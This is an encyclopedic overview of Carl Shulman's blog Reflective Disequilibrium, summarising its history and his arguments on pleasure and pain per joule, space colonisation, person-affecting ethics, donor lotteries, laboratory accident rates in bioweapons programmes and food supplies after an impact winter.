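# Reflective Disequilibrium, Carl Shulman's blog on ethics, catastrophic risk and the long-run future

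## The blog, its author and the ideas it assumes

*Reflective Disequilibrium* is a blog started in March 2012 by Carl Shulman, a Canadian-American researcher who writes on ethics, catastrophic risk and the long-run future. Its posts are part of the literature of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. The name reverses "reflective equilibrium", the philosopher John Rawls's term for the state in which a person's general principles and particular moral judgements fit together after the person has adjusted both.

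The blog contains only part of Shulman's work. Much of the rest appeared in academic papers, on other people's websites or in interviews, so readers can easily credit the blog with an argument he made elsewhere.

### Output since 2012

The fullest record of Shulman's writing is Issa Rice's *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* (2020), a dated list that runs from December 2006 to November 2019. Before starting his own blog, Shulman had written for Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog; LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI; and 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. The last of six pieces for 80,000 Hours came out on 25 February 2012. The earliest *Reflective Disequilibrium* post that Rice lists came out a month later, on 24 March, and is about whether pain and pleasure take the same amount of energy to produce.

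An archive sidebar from April 2015 lists 12 posts for 2012, 8 for 2013 and 18 for 2014. Rice lists one fewer in each of those years. The 2012 difference is in March, for which the sidebar lists two posts and Rice one, so the sidebar's count is probably better. Rice then lists four posts in 2015, two in 2016, none in 2017, three within four days of October 2018, and one in November 2019. Two more are dated 15 October 2020: *Envisioning a world immune to global catastrophic biological risks* (2020) and a companion piece on accidental releases from bioweapons programmes. No later post has been found. The blog therefore has at least 50 posts, 38 of them from 2012 to 2014.

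The busiest month was January 2014, with eight posts, most of them short. In May, Shulman published three pieces of more than 4,000 words each, two of them on foreign workers in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The blog then slowed sharply, partly because Shulman was also posting on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. One piece there, from December 2016, runs to nearly 5,900 words, longer than anything Rice counted on the blog. The number of published posts is also a poor measure of how much Shulman was drafting, since Rice quotes a description of "a giant folder of hundreds of blog post drafts".

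### Shulman's roles and the funder's interest

That long Forum piece, Shulman's *Risk-neutral donors should plan to make bets at the margin* (2016), opens with a disclosure that is still the best short guide to his affiliations. At the end of 2016 he worked for the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford University research centre, and did "significant consulting" for Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker whose main backer is the foundation Good Ventures. He had earlier worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, consulted for 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, and advised a pooled giving fund on its donations. He ended the disclosure by saying that he was writing only for himself.

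The EA Forum wiki's *Carl Shulman* adds that he earlier earned a philosophy degree from Harvard, attended law school at New York University, and worked at the hedge fund Clarium Capital and the law firm Reed Smith. It also gives his title at 80,000 Hours as Director of Careers Research, a post that Rice places in early 2012. According to the wiki, Shulman also administers a $5 million discretionary fund at the Centre for Effective Altruism, with money from an Open Philanthropy grant.

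These ties matter for the posts on charity. In the 2016 post, Shulman argues that small donors can do at least as well as Open Philanthropy's marginal grants, partly through donor lotteries (pools in which one randomly drawn donor decides where all the money goes). Open Philanthropy was his client, and he had persuaded the organiser of the lottery he recommended to run it. He disclosed both facts but did not say when the consulting began, so it is unclear whether Open Philanthropy was already a client when he blogged about Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell in December 2013.

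FHI closed in 2024, so *Carl Shulman*, an anonymous profile on AI Prophecy Index, dates his time there from 2012 to 2024. Some biographies, including the wiki's, still list the position as current. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Shulman's link with the funder continued after the blog's active years. In *I'm interviewing Carl Shulman*, Robert Wiblin (2023) introduced him as "advisor to Open Philanthropy" when asking Forum readers for questions for his interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

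Open Philanthropy's website holds a printout, made on 1 April 2015, of Shulman's *What to eat during impact winter?* (2012), a post on what people could eat if dust or smoke blocked the sun. The copy includes the sidebar with the yearly counts. Grantmakers commonly store such copies so that the links in their reports keep working. This one is good evidence that someone at Open Philanthropy consulted the post, but it does not show how much the post influenced any decision.

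The funder's interest in Shulman's way of thinking is more clearly documented. In August 2016 Luke Muehlhauser, then a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, interviewed him for an investigation into which kinds of beings deserve moral concern and might therefore warrant grants. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Carl Shulman, August 19, 2016* (2016) records that they discussed procedures for examining one's own moral intuitions. The web summary, Open Philanthropy's *Carl Shulman, Research Associate, Future of Humanity Institute* (2016), now on Coefficient Giving's site, lists some of these procedures, which come close to describing the method behind the blog's title: looking for the sources of an intuition, asking under what conditions one would have had a different one, and trying to project which moral policies one would endorse after further thought.

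### What a post looks like

In a typical post, Shulman takes one narrow question and tries to estimate the answer numerically, or at least determine its direction. By Rice's word counts, half of the posts have fewer than about 1,150 words, including quotations and tables. Eight of the eleven posts over 2,000 words date from 2014.

Many of the blog's posts begin with a summary that states the conclusion. In the opening paragraph of *Person-affecting views may be dominated by possibilities of large future populations* (2019), Shulman states the view he is criticizing, names a philosopher who holds it, calls the facts behind it questionable and lists the three possibilities that he argues undermine it. When LessWrong users discussed *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications*, one of them suggested copying these summaries into the list, since Shulman had already written so many.

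The earliest posts are looser. In the impact-winter post, Shulman asks whether such a disaster would end the species or only kill a very large number of people, names the kinds of evidence that bear on the question, and calls what follows a "first-pass look". He then goes through the possible food sources one at a time, with rough figures from United Nations statistics where he has them. Near the end he qualifies his total, conceding that a real catastrophe would wreck transport and set people against one another. He promises a follow-up on social collapse, but the closest item Rice lists is an interview with a climate scientist six months later.

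The comments under that post show how readers could change a text. Jesper Östman asked why Shulman assumed a single year without agriculture when some research on nuclear war pointed to several, and the thread shows no reply from Shulman. David Denkenberger wrote that he had done a good deal of work on the subject and invited contact. The post now includes an extra food source, with a note crediting Denkenberger. A novelist who had explored the same scenario in fiction was gloomier about social order, and Shulman agreed that infighting creates a gap between what is technically feasible and what would happen.

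This amount of discussion was about normal. As of June 2017, the typical post had four comments, including Shulman's own replies, and nine posts had none. A 2013 post on vegan advocacy and wild animals had the most, with 26. Far more debate took place on Overcoming Bias, which Shulman joined as a co-blogger in October 2012. He published three posts on both sites that November and December. By Rice's count, they drew a total of four comments on *Reflective Disequilibrium* and 168 on Overcoming Bias, so the latter is the better place to look for objections to them.

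### What the posts are about

The table groups 47 posts under headings based on their titles. Rice lists 45 of them, and the other two are from October 2020. Some posts would fit under more than one heading.

| Subject | Posts | Examples of topics |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing and funding charities | 11 | GiveWell's recommendations, large and small donors, saving as a cause |
| Migration | 7 | Open borders, foreign workers in Singapore and the Gulf |
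| Animals | 6 | Farm animals, wild animals, brain size |
| Ethical theory | 6 | Future people, discounting, self-sacrifice |
| Catastrophic risk | 5 | Nuclear winter, asteroid impacts, pandemics |
| Poverty, health and the measurement of welfare | 4 | Income and happiness, cancer and malaria |
| Space and the far future | 4 | Settling other solar systems |
| Indirect effects of good deeds | 3 | Saving a life in past centuries, innovation |
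| Fraud in research | 1 | Fields with no real effects to find |

The blog's topics shifted over the years. All but one of the 2012 posts that Rice lists deal with ethical theory, catastrophes or space, and the exception is about breeding happier livestock. In 2013 and 2014 Shulman turned to present-day issues, with 19 of the 24 listed posts concerning charity, migration or poverty. The six posts from 2018 onwards return to the long run and include more history than the earlier ones.

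None of the 47 titles is about AI takeoff (how quickly AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it) or about arms races between the builders of AI. This may surprise readers who know Shulman by reputation, since the AI Prophecy Index describes him first as an "AI policy researcher". AI may well come up in passing in the posts, and the three that Rice missed could be exceptions. But the pieces with titles on these subjects came out elsewhere. "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff" was a post on Overcoming Bias in November 2008. "Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions" was a 2009 conference paper, and "Racing to the precipice", which Shulman wrote with Stuart Armstrong and Nick Bostrom, appeared in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016. His fullest spoken discussion of AI is in podcast interviews.

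### Concepts the posts take for granted

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. A disaster can kill billions of people without being existential, if the survivors eventually recover. The philosopher Derek Parfit gives the clearest argument for caring so much about this difference, in a passage with which Shulman opens *Nuclear winter and human extinction* (2012). Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He holds that the step from 99% to 100% is much worse than the step from peace to 99%, because it also prevents all the civilised history that might have followed. He thinks most people believe the opposite. In a comment characteristic of the blog, Shulman wrote that philosophers had discussed the ethics of the example at length, but almost nobody had asked how likely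 the third outcome was.

Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes of a choice, each weighted by its probability. One chance in 100 of directing $100,000 has an expected value of $1,000, and a "risk-neutral" donor values that chance the same as $1,000 for certain. Very small probabilities can therefore count for a lot when the stakes are high enough. Suppose, for illustration, that ten trillion people will live in the future unless humanity dies out first. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million is then worth ten million lives in expectation. Some people take such results as a reason to work on extinction risks, while others take them as a sign that the method is flawed. Shulman knew this worry well, and the title of one of his posts from July 2012 includes "Pascal's Mugging", the usual name for cases in which a tiny probability of a vast payoff outweighs every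 other consideration.

Total utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of well-being, counting suffering as negative, over everyone who ever lives. On this view, an extra happy person makes the world better even if nobody who already exists gains anything. Many people find this hard to accept, since it seems that an act cannot be wrong if it is worse for no one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains that classical utilitarians readily call that intuition false and compare aggregate well-being across whole populations. The posts do not require readers to agree with them. In the 2019 post, Shulman argues from within the rival, person-affecting view, on which an act is good or bad only through its effects on people who would exist whether or not it was done.

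A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer, whether someone copied it from a brain or built it as an AI. Whole brain emulation means copying a particular brain by simulating it in enough detail that the simulation behaves as that brain would. Digital minds matter to someone who adds up well-being because copies of a program can multiply as fast as people can make hardware to run them. Future populations could then be far larger than any population with human bodies, and the energy needed to produce a pleasant or painful experience, the subject of the March 2012 post, would matter in practice.

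The extreme case is called hedonium, meaning hardware optimised to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy. The EA wiki lists it among Shulman's original ideas, but the entry's editors argued about that. One doubted that the basic idea was new. Another replied that the original part was the claim that, for a utilitarian who values only pleasure and the absence of pain, actions are right roughly in proportion to how much they raise the probability of a universe full of hedonium.

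## Arguments from thought experiments and simple models

### Pain and pleasure per joule

In March 2012, in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman discussed hedonium, hardware optimised to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy, and its opposite, which he called dolorium and which is optimised to produce the most pain. A utilitarian who hopes for a universe full of hedonium also has to think about the possibility of one full of dolorium. The EA Forum's *Hedonium* entry credits Shulman with introducing the word "hedonium" in that post, two years before the philosopher Nick Bostrom used it in *Superintelligence*.

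Shulman imagines computers so efficient that they can run emulations of animal nervous systems on far less energy than the animals use. He defines H as the number of hedons (units of pleasure) that hedonium produces per joule, and D as the number of dolors (units of pain) that dolorium produces per joule. By default, he expects that H = D, "by symmetry".

Suppose a civilisation spends a share f of its energy on hedonium, which produces H units of pleasure per joule, and the rest on dolorium, which produces D units of pain per joule. The net result per joule is fH − (1 − f)D. If H = D, the total is positive as long as more than half the energy goes to hedonium. If D is ten times H, hedonium needs more than ten elevenths of the energy, or about 91%. Anyone who believes pain is that much easier to produce should fear a large future even if most of the people shaping it are kind.

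Shulman offers an evolutionary explanation for why the worst pains people know appear stronger than the best pleasures, an imbalance that seems to count against equality between pain and pleasure. A deadly injury ends an animal's chances to reproduce, while one sex act adds comparatively little to its reproductive success, so natural selection may have made the pain of the injury greater than the pleasure of orgasm. Someone designing a mind from scratch would not have to copy that imbalance. Shulman sees no problem in the idea of much more intense pleasures, strong enough that a life combining them with great pains would be satisfying on balance.

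Simon Knutsson (2017), who writes on the ethics of suffering, accepts that future minds could feel more pleasure and pain than humans do, but objects that nobody has defined a hedon. He asks whether a "fearon" or a "pridon", units of fear and pride, takes more energy to make. The question has no answer until someone defines the units. One standard proposal is to count just noticeable differences, the smallest changes in feeling that a subject can detect. But an engineer could then build a machine that registers a vast number of tiny differences without suffering badly in any sense that people care about.

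Knutsson also separates efficiency from intensity. Hedonium maximises total pleasure per joule, and the best way to do that might be to run many mild pleasures. So H could equal D even if the worst possible pain were far more intense than the best possible pleasure. The equation also leaves out the resources needed to invent the hardware, which might be lower for pain.

One could set the units by choice, so that a pain and a pleasure are the same size if someone would accept the one to get the other. Shulman leans this way when he says the symmetry seems to hold if one uses data such as agents' choices and the number of neuron-equivalents involved. But all recorded choices come from humans and other animals, whose balance of pain and pleasure he has just called an accident of evolution. If moral judgement sets the exchange rate instead, equality becomes partly a matter of definition, a danger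 Shulman notes. Knutsson's objection therefore seems to defeat H = D as an estimate, but not the more modest point that the feelings of evolved animals are weak evidence about what designed minds could feel.

Magnus Vinding disputes even that point in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* (2022). He grants that an animal loses more from death than it gains from sex, but he doubts that pleasure is a positive quantity at all. Animals may act to quiet cravings, and the best state available to them may be one in which nothing bothers them, as Epicurus held. Pain would then have no equally large opposite. Vinding adds that limited experience is a reason for caution in both directions, since most people have not felt the worst suffering either.

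Vinding's main argument is moral. Even if the best pleasure and the worst pain were equally intense, it would not follow that the pleasure could make up for the pain. He argues that full symmetry would imply, at least in theory, that torturing some beings for the enjoyment of others can be right. When Shulman calls a mixture "satisfying on balance", Vinding asks who is satisfied, since a being in extreme pain may insist that nothing could compensate for it. This is a serious objection to classical utilitarianism, but H and D are production rates, so someone could accept that they are equal and still care far more about the pain.

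Vinding's remark about competition is a stronger objection to the forecast. If strong suffering helped animals compete, it may help future minds too, and a fiercely competitive future could bring back the imbalance that designers were expected to remove.

### Eudaimonians and Locusts

Shulman had considered a version of that problem on the blog in September 2012. He imagined two advanced civilisations, close neighbours in an otherwise empty universe, that start to colonise it at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into large numbers of rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible, and they produce little welfare or even negative welfare. Shulman argues that the two would end up with almost equal shares of the universe, even though the Locusts spend nothing on happiness, because the Eudaimonians can also spread at close to top speed and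 wait to create happy lives until there is nowhere left to colonise.

This plan slows the probes slightly because the instructions add weight. The fastest colonisers would probably be self-replicating probes, which travel to a star, build more probes from what they find there and send them on. Each must already carry an AI system, star maps and a huge technical library. Shulman guesses that instructions to make happy lives later might add one part in a billion to that data, which is a small part of the craft's weight along with engines, fuel and machinery. He puts the loss of speed at perhaps one part in a trillion. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would be 0.01 light-years behind the Locusts after the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years.

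The gap is 0.01 light-years, so probes travelling at close to the speed of light would arrive less than four days late after a journey of 10 billion years. Meteorite impacts and the uneven spacing of stars would matter far more. The orders could be even shorter if they only required the probes to obey messages that follow them from home.

Even this handicap would eventually be decisive in an endless universe full of free resources. If the two civilisations start 10 light-years apart and the penalty is one in a trillion, the faster probes must travel 10 trillion light-years to gain 10 light-years on the slower ones. The gap then keeps growing until the faster probes surround the slower ones. But the real universe is expanding, and distant galaxies recede too fast for any probe to reach. Shulman puts the limit at a few billion light-years, which is far too short a distance for the handicap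 to matter.

Another worry is that the probes' instructions might decay. If they mutated as animal genes do, selection over millions of generations would favour any line of probes that lost its interest in happiness. Digital data is much easier to protect, because a probe can compare several copies and repair errors with error-correcting codes. Shulman claims only that harmful mutations would be many orders of magnitude rarer than in living things.

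Robin Hanson, whose idea of "burning the cosmic commons" prompted the post, largely agreed in the comments. In his scenario, colonists wreck whole star systems for a tiny gain in speed. Shulman argued in the post that the Eudaimonians would do the same while the gain was worth having, and stop as the universe filled up. Hanson accepted that patient colonists could keep a large share if they held a large share of the frontier at the start, but warned that the plan needs a lot of foresight and self-control. A commenter replied that building patience into a probe is a different task from finding a patient human. That is fair, but humans would still have to choose to build it in before the first launch.

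Another commenter was more pessimistic, worrying that settled systems might have to devote all their resources to defence, that probes running out of energy might feel something like starvation, and that rich people's private simulations might include victims. Shulman answered that the distances between stars favour the defender and that threatened colonists could quickly use up their energy on computation. He allowed that war might disrupt very slow plans, such as waiting trillions of years for a colder universe in which each joule supports more computation. He said that probes would be mostly engines and fuel, with little room for minds. He expected concern about cruelty to keep growing, and thought that a committed minority could use few resources to create enough hedonium to outweigh a good deal of suffering. The commenter was slightly less pessimistic after this reply.

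Defence looks like the weak point in Shulman's argument. The disadvantage of a trillionth applies to travel, and it is small because a set of orders weighs almost nothing. Eudaimonians who border Locusts that put every resource into weapons would also need resources for defence after the travelling stops, and Shulman doesn't estimate how much. His argument does answer the claim that speed alone must drive out everything else. That matters a great deal by his reckoning, since an even split without waste would be half as good as a universe run entirely by Eudaimonians.

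### Theories that give future people less weight

These arguments matter only if it is good to create happy people. Under the person-affecting view in Shulman's 2019 post, only "necessary" people, who will exist whatever we choose, count morally, while "contingent" people, whose existence depends on our choice, do not, whether they are happy or miserable. Almost any act soon changes who conceives children and when, so nearly everyone in the far future is contingent. The philosopher Michael Plant concluded that altruists should concentrate on long-lived creatures alive now, such as humans and dogs, rather than on the distant future.

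Shulman grants the ethical premise but disputes how many people it covers. He looks for ways that enormous numbers of necessary people, or enormous amounts of life for them, could depend on what happens in the long run.

The simplest argument concerns life extension. If technology lets some people now alive survive for a very long time, the far future is part of their lives. Shulman quotes an earlier argument of Bostrom's that sudden extinction would deprive the average living person of about 40 years. Bostrom thought it overconfident to put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs below, say, 1%, and imagined survivors living for perhaps billions of subjective years. A 1% chance of one billion years is 10 million years in expectation, far more than 40. But the practical advice differs from a total utilitarian's. Someone who cares only about necessary people also wants the technology to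 arrive while those people are alive, so they have a reason to avoid delay even when it makes the future safer.

The argument about aliens depends on the speed of light. Suppose a civilisation will be living a billion light-years away when the first traces of our activity reach it, a billion years from now. Nothing we do can affect who is alive there at that moment, so those aliens are necessary people. After that, stray radiation from Earth alters which aliens are born, so the newcomers are contingent people. But if the aliens live for centuries or longer, signals or ships sent later from Earth could still help or harm those who were alive when the first traces arrived. With billions of galaxies in reach, there could be vast numbers of them. Oddly, this implies that humanity's own descendants matter mainly as a means of helping aliens. Shulman concedes that the stakes are smaller than on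 a total view, and that nobody knows whether the aliens exist.

In the fission thought experiment, surgeons move the two halves of your brain into two empty heads, and both patients wake up with your memories and character. They cannot both be identical to you, since they can differ from each other. One may be hungry while the other is not. Some philosophers reply that there were two people all along, sharing a body until the operation. On that account both patients are necessary people, and the same might be true of every copy made of a digital mind. People alive today could then give rise to an immense population in which everyone counts morally.

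Other philosophers, including Derek Parfit, hold that you survive only if you have a single successor. On this view, fission is a kind of death, and both patients are new, contingent people. Shulman acknowledges that if they are right, fission does not produce a vast necessary population.

By 2024, philosophers were discussing fission as an objection to person-affecting views in general. These views appeal partly because they avoid uncomfortable calculations. Suppose $4,500 would either save a child who then lives 70 more years, or cut the risk of human extinction by one part in ten quadrillion. If survival means a hundred quadrillion future lives of 70 years each, the second option adds ten lives, or 700 years, in expectation. Most people would still save the child, and a person-affecting view explains why. But if every product of fission counts, similar calculations apply, and one could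 be required to make great sacrifices so that someone can split into many people with lives barely worth living. If only some of them count, the theory ignores people with as good a claim as anyone to be the original person, and it no longer seems very person-affecting.

One proposed repair gives full weight to the best-off successor, a fraction r to the next, r² to the one after, and so on. If none of the lives is bad, the total cannot exceed 1/(1 − r) times the welfare of the best-off. If r is one half, a billion copies count for at most twice as much as one. A person-affecting theorist who adopted this rule could accept that people survive fission and still reject the conclusion Shulman draws from it.

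The 2019 argument therefore depends mostly on life extension, which requires neither aliens nor a disputed theory of identity. But the life extension case does require letting a small chance of an enormous benefit decide the question, and some people hold person-affecting views because they distrust that kind of reasoning.

In another blog post, Shulman applied the same method to average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. The size of the future can matter on this view, though it seems not to, because the average includes the dead. Let p be the number of beings beyond our influence and n the number of new lives, each better than the existing average by an amount w. The average then rises by wn/(n + p). While n is small compared with p, doubling n nearly doubles the gain, much as it would under total utilitarianism, which adds up welfare.

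Shulman guesses that past humans outnumber the present population by less than a hundred to one. If p is 100 generations, one better-off generation raises the average by about 1% of w, while a huge future raises it by nearly the whole of w, about a hundred times as much. If past animals count too, the ratio is in the millions. Commenters objected that hardly any philosophers defend the average view. Tarsney and Thomas (2020) later proved in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that the effect is much more general, because a wide range of theories that do not simply add up welfare converge on theories that do, given a large enough background population. Average utilitarianism, for instance, converges on critical-level utilitarianism, on which a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above a fixed level.

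Shulman acknowledges that the larger the background population, the less anyone can change the average. A person who gives some weight to several moral theories might therefore conclude that almost nothing is at stake on the average view, and follow another theory instead. Whether the future gains or loses priority then depends on how one compares stakes across theories, and there is no agreed way to do that.

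### Donor lotteries and risk-neutral giving

The expected values in Shulman's 2016 Forum post on donor lotteries are much easier to check. He asks what someone with $1,000 to give should do when foundations with billions of dollars and full-time staff are looking for the same opportunities.

Suppose 100 people each put $1,000 into a lottery for control of the $100,000 total. Each still directs $1,000 in expectation, but research becomes far more valuable to the winner. If 50 hours of study would make a donation 20% more effective, it would add the equivalent of $200 for a donor acting alone and $20,000 for the winner. Only the winner has to do the research, so each entrant spends half an hour on it in expectation. The winner can also do things that would be absurd for $1,000, such as taking time off work, inviting proposals or paying someone to check a charity's claims.

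Shulman then argues that a small donor can always match the value of a large funder's "last dollar", the least valuable grant the funder will end up making, and so should give elsewhere only when expecting to do better. A donor who thinks the funder chooses better can give $1,000 to a charity the funder already supports and ask the funder to reduce its own grant by the same amount, which adds $1,000 to the funder's reserves.

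Shulman thinks small donors can often find better uses for a dollar than very large donors can. Good Ventures then had around $10 billion and was saving most of it for later. If returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of a field's budget does equal good, an extra dollar does 90% less good once the field has grown tenfold and 99% less once it has grown a hundredfold. An early donor can take the best opportunities before that growth happens. Smaller donors also have less to lose from a controversial grant, and they can spend more time on each dollar. By Shulman's estimate, Open Philanthropy was allocating well over $1,000 for every hour its staff worked. A charity with several donors can also more easily risk displeasing one of them. He concludes that the best size for a donor is somewhere between $100,000 and $100 million, and advises small donors to move towards that range in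 stages.

He offers less evidence from experience. He cites a fund he advised, which backed effective altruist organisations and work on AI risk years before Open Philanthropy did. He gives no measured results, and he admits that being early does not show that the fund's grants did more good per dollar than Open Philanthropy's last dollar will.

Readers of the Forum post had practical doubts. If most donors hand the decision to a winner, fewer people learn to judge charities. Shulman agreed that some donors might keep part of their money for practice. A donor who spots a small gap in a charity's budget can fill it without waiting for a draw. Someone else argued that if large funders have taken the best opportunities, a person choosing between charity and other uses of money has a reason to give less. Shulman treated that as a subject for another post but noted that research was also finding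 better places to give.

Shulman himself raises a more basic limit, which is that risk neutrality makes sense only while the last dollar in the pool does as much good as the first. If the best charity can use only a few hundred thousand dollars, a 10% chance of directing $1 million may be worth less than $100,000 for certain. And if a charity's main supporter enters a lottery and loses, the charity may suddenly be short of money. Shulman suggests that such large donors hold a lottery among supporters of the same cause, so that the winner will at least care about that cause.

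The argument also does not carry over to risky investments. A lottery moves money between donors and leaves the total unchanged, but when share prices fall, many donors become poorer together and the causes they share lose funding all at once. Donors disagree about how much caution this calls for. Some argue that the needs of the very poor have little to do with the stock market, and that extra money can always reach another family, so the good done by each extra dollar falls slowly. Others reply that a booming economy also enriches other funders and the poor, so an investor's gains arrive when they are less useful. A donor could reasonably put $1,000 into Shulman's lottery and keep the rest of a charitable fund in bonds.

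## Estimates from historical records and public data

Shulman based several other posts on published data, such as laboratory accident reports, United Nations food tables and lists of brain weights. The calculations are usually short, and most of the uncertainty is about what the data measure and whether they apply to the case he cares about.

### Laboratory accidents and biological weapons

In *What do historical statistics teach us about the accidental release* (2020), Shulman asks how often a secret programme to build pandemic weapons would release one by mistake. He takes his accident rate from high-security laboratories at the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which recorded 3 accidental infections in 634,500 hours of work between 1982 and 2003. At 2,000 hours per worker per year, that is 3 infections in about 317 worker-years, or roughly one per 100 worker-years.

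He then applies the American rate to 20 years of the Soviet bioweapons programme, the largest known. Its staff of about 50,000 worked a million person-years in that time, which implies about 10,000 infections if they all faced that rate. If only 10,000 scientists did, the estimate is 2,000.

Three infections are too few for a precise estimate. By the usual 95% range for such a small count, the true rate could have been anywhere from a fifth of the observed rate to nearly three times it, so the projection could be anywhere from 400 to 28,000. Other records can give much lower numbers. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler et al., 2013) cites 11 infections in US reports from 2004 to 2010, none of which killed anyone or spread further. About 10,600 people had approved access to dangerous agents in 2010. If that number held for all seven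 years, there was one infection per 6,800 person-years, and the Soviet projection falls to between 30 and 150. Part of the gap must come from people who had approval but seldom handled anything dangerous. Missing reports may also explain some of it, since *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* says that every such list is incomplete, partly because laboratories report on themselves.

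Canada requires laboratory exposures to be reported. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2022* (Abalos, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023) reports 40 exposures and two suspected infections, or about one suspected infection per 500 licences. That is close to another American figure in Shulman's post, 0.2% per laboratory per year, although a licence is not exactly equivalent to a laboratory.

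Shulman argues that infections could have been common without causing a pandemic because the Soviet programme worked almost entirely with diseases that spread poorly between people. In his table of more than 30 diseases that it reportedly studied, only smallpox and influenza could have kept spreading from person to person in the Soviet Union of the 1980s. Staff had a vaccine against smallpox, and influenza kills a far smaller share of those it infects. Some accidents did reach the public. An anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people, and a smallpox release near the Aral Sea in 1971 infected ten, killing the three who were unvaccinated.

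Shulman thinks the programme was trying to make pandemic weapons but lacked the technology, and that a future programme that succeeded would have similar accidents with a disease that spreads. He cites a simulation by Merler and colleagues in which one laboratory infection with a pandemic influenza had a 10 to 20% chance of escaping control. At 10% each, 30 infections would give a 96% chance of at least one escape, so his warning holds even at the lower accident rate. It is weaker if only a tenth of the work involves such a disease, because three infections would give a 27% chance.

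Small changes in assumptions can produce vastly different estimates. *Gain-of-Function Research* reports that Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, whose accident rates Shulman used, estimated a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year for work on new transmissible influenza viruses. The virologist Ron Fouchier started from the same data, allowed for the special precautions in his own work, and estimated one pandemic every 33 billion years, which requires more confidence in those precautions than any accident record could support.

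Shulman ranks accident above deliberate use because only a suicidal government would release a weapon that would devastate its own people. He treats the rate of nuclear war as an upper limit on the risk of deliberate use, and puts that rate so far at less than once in centuries for each nuclear power. The Soviet programme accidentally released diseases several times in about a decade, which is at least ten times as often. But this reasoning applies to states, and a thief or a disgruntled employee may not share a government's fear of retaliation or infection at home. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites an assessment of American research on potential pandemic pathogens, according to which deliberate misuse is about as serious a risk as accidents.

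Most of the Soviet accidents in the post come from *Biohazard*, the memoir of Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who later defected. Shulman notes doubts about its reliability but finds the accidents it describes consistent with his projection. Alibek thought dozens of staff had died, perhaps more than 100. An old compilation of 3,921 laboratory infections gives a death rate of 4.2%. At that rate, 2,000 infections would kill about 84 people, which fits the low end of Alibek's estimate. But one man's guess is a weak test, and Soviet staff also had vaccines and antibiotics.

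### How the period of biological risk might end

The more hopeful companion post, *Envisioning a world immune to global catastrophic biological risks*, concerns natural or man-made outbreaks that could cause disaster worldwide. If the chance of an outbreak that ended civilisation stayed at 0.05% a year, civilisation's expected lifespan would be about 2,000 years. If the risk eventually fell to almost nothing, the dangerous years would be a "time of perils" before a much longer safe period.

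Shulman expects cheap genetic sequencing to do much of the work of stopping outbreaks. Sequencing all the DNA and RNA in sewage, or in the water that collects in a building's air conditioning, could reveal a previously unknown organism as it spreads. Authorities could then isolate carriers. In the Italian town of Vò, universal testing in 2020 found that 3% of residents had COVID-19. Ten days later the share was 0.3%, and it then fell to zero. He thinks many countries will have enough sequencing capacity for continuous surveillance by 2050.

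The other defence is to filter and sterilise the air and surfaces of ordinary buildings, as laboratories at the highest US biosafety level, BSL-4, already do. These laboratories cost $700 to $1,200 per square foot, while homes in San Francisco sold for around $1,000 per square foot. The comparison makes the laboratories look more affordable than they are, because San Francisco prices include scarce land. Protecting farms would also cost far more. Shulman guesses that some rich countries could do this with years of warning and an effort on the scale of the Second World War. He expects countries to build the defences in advance only if AI and robotics make them much richer, or if the threat becomes obvious.

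Shulman prefers these defences partly because they give little help to an attacker. A technology with a 60% chance of doing some amount of good and a 40% chance of doing equal harm has an expected benefit of only a fifth of that good. However, he thinks better protective equipment would make a weapons programme safer for its own staff and so remove a reason not to start one.

Recent evidence gives this plan mixed support. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (2026) cites 309 laboratory incidents between 2000 and 2021, 69.3% of which involved procedural errors by staff. One of the 2003 SARS escapes was from a BSL-4 laboratory in Taiwan. Whole populations living behind such barriers would also make mistakes. Asimov Press' *Defense-Forward Biosecurity* explains that detection methods which combine several kinds of biological data need samples from many earlier infections before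 they can reliably recognise a new one. A more modest use of Shulman's idea is to test the people most likely to start an accidental outbreak, which would need far less equipment than monitoring every building. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) examines this approach for laboratory staff.

### Food after an impact or a nuclear war

In his earlier work on catastrophes, Shulman had asked whether anyone would survive. In *What to eat during impact winter?*, the May 2012 post that Open Philanthropy kept on file, he started by estimating how long grain stocks would last. The world produced about 2.3 billion tons of cereals a year and held 22% of that in stock, enough for 80 days. But people ate only 46% of the grain, and the rest went to animals, fuel, seed and waste. If nearly all of it went to people instead, the stocks would last almost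 half a year.

Shulman thought slaughtering the world's livestock would save feed and provide about as much food as the grain stocks. That estimate seems too high, because his figures for a year of animal products include 700 million tons of milk, which slaughtered cows would not produce. Meat alone comes to about 300 million tons, or 60% of the stored grain by weight. Grain and meat together would replace about nine months of the grain people normally eat. With fish, body fat and strict rationing, it is still plausible that supplies could keep most people alive through a year without farming, as he concluded. His conclusion applies much less to a disaster lasting several years, or one in which the food does not reach the hungry.

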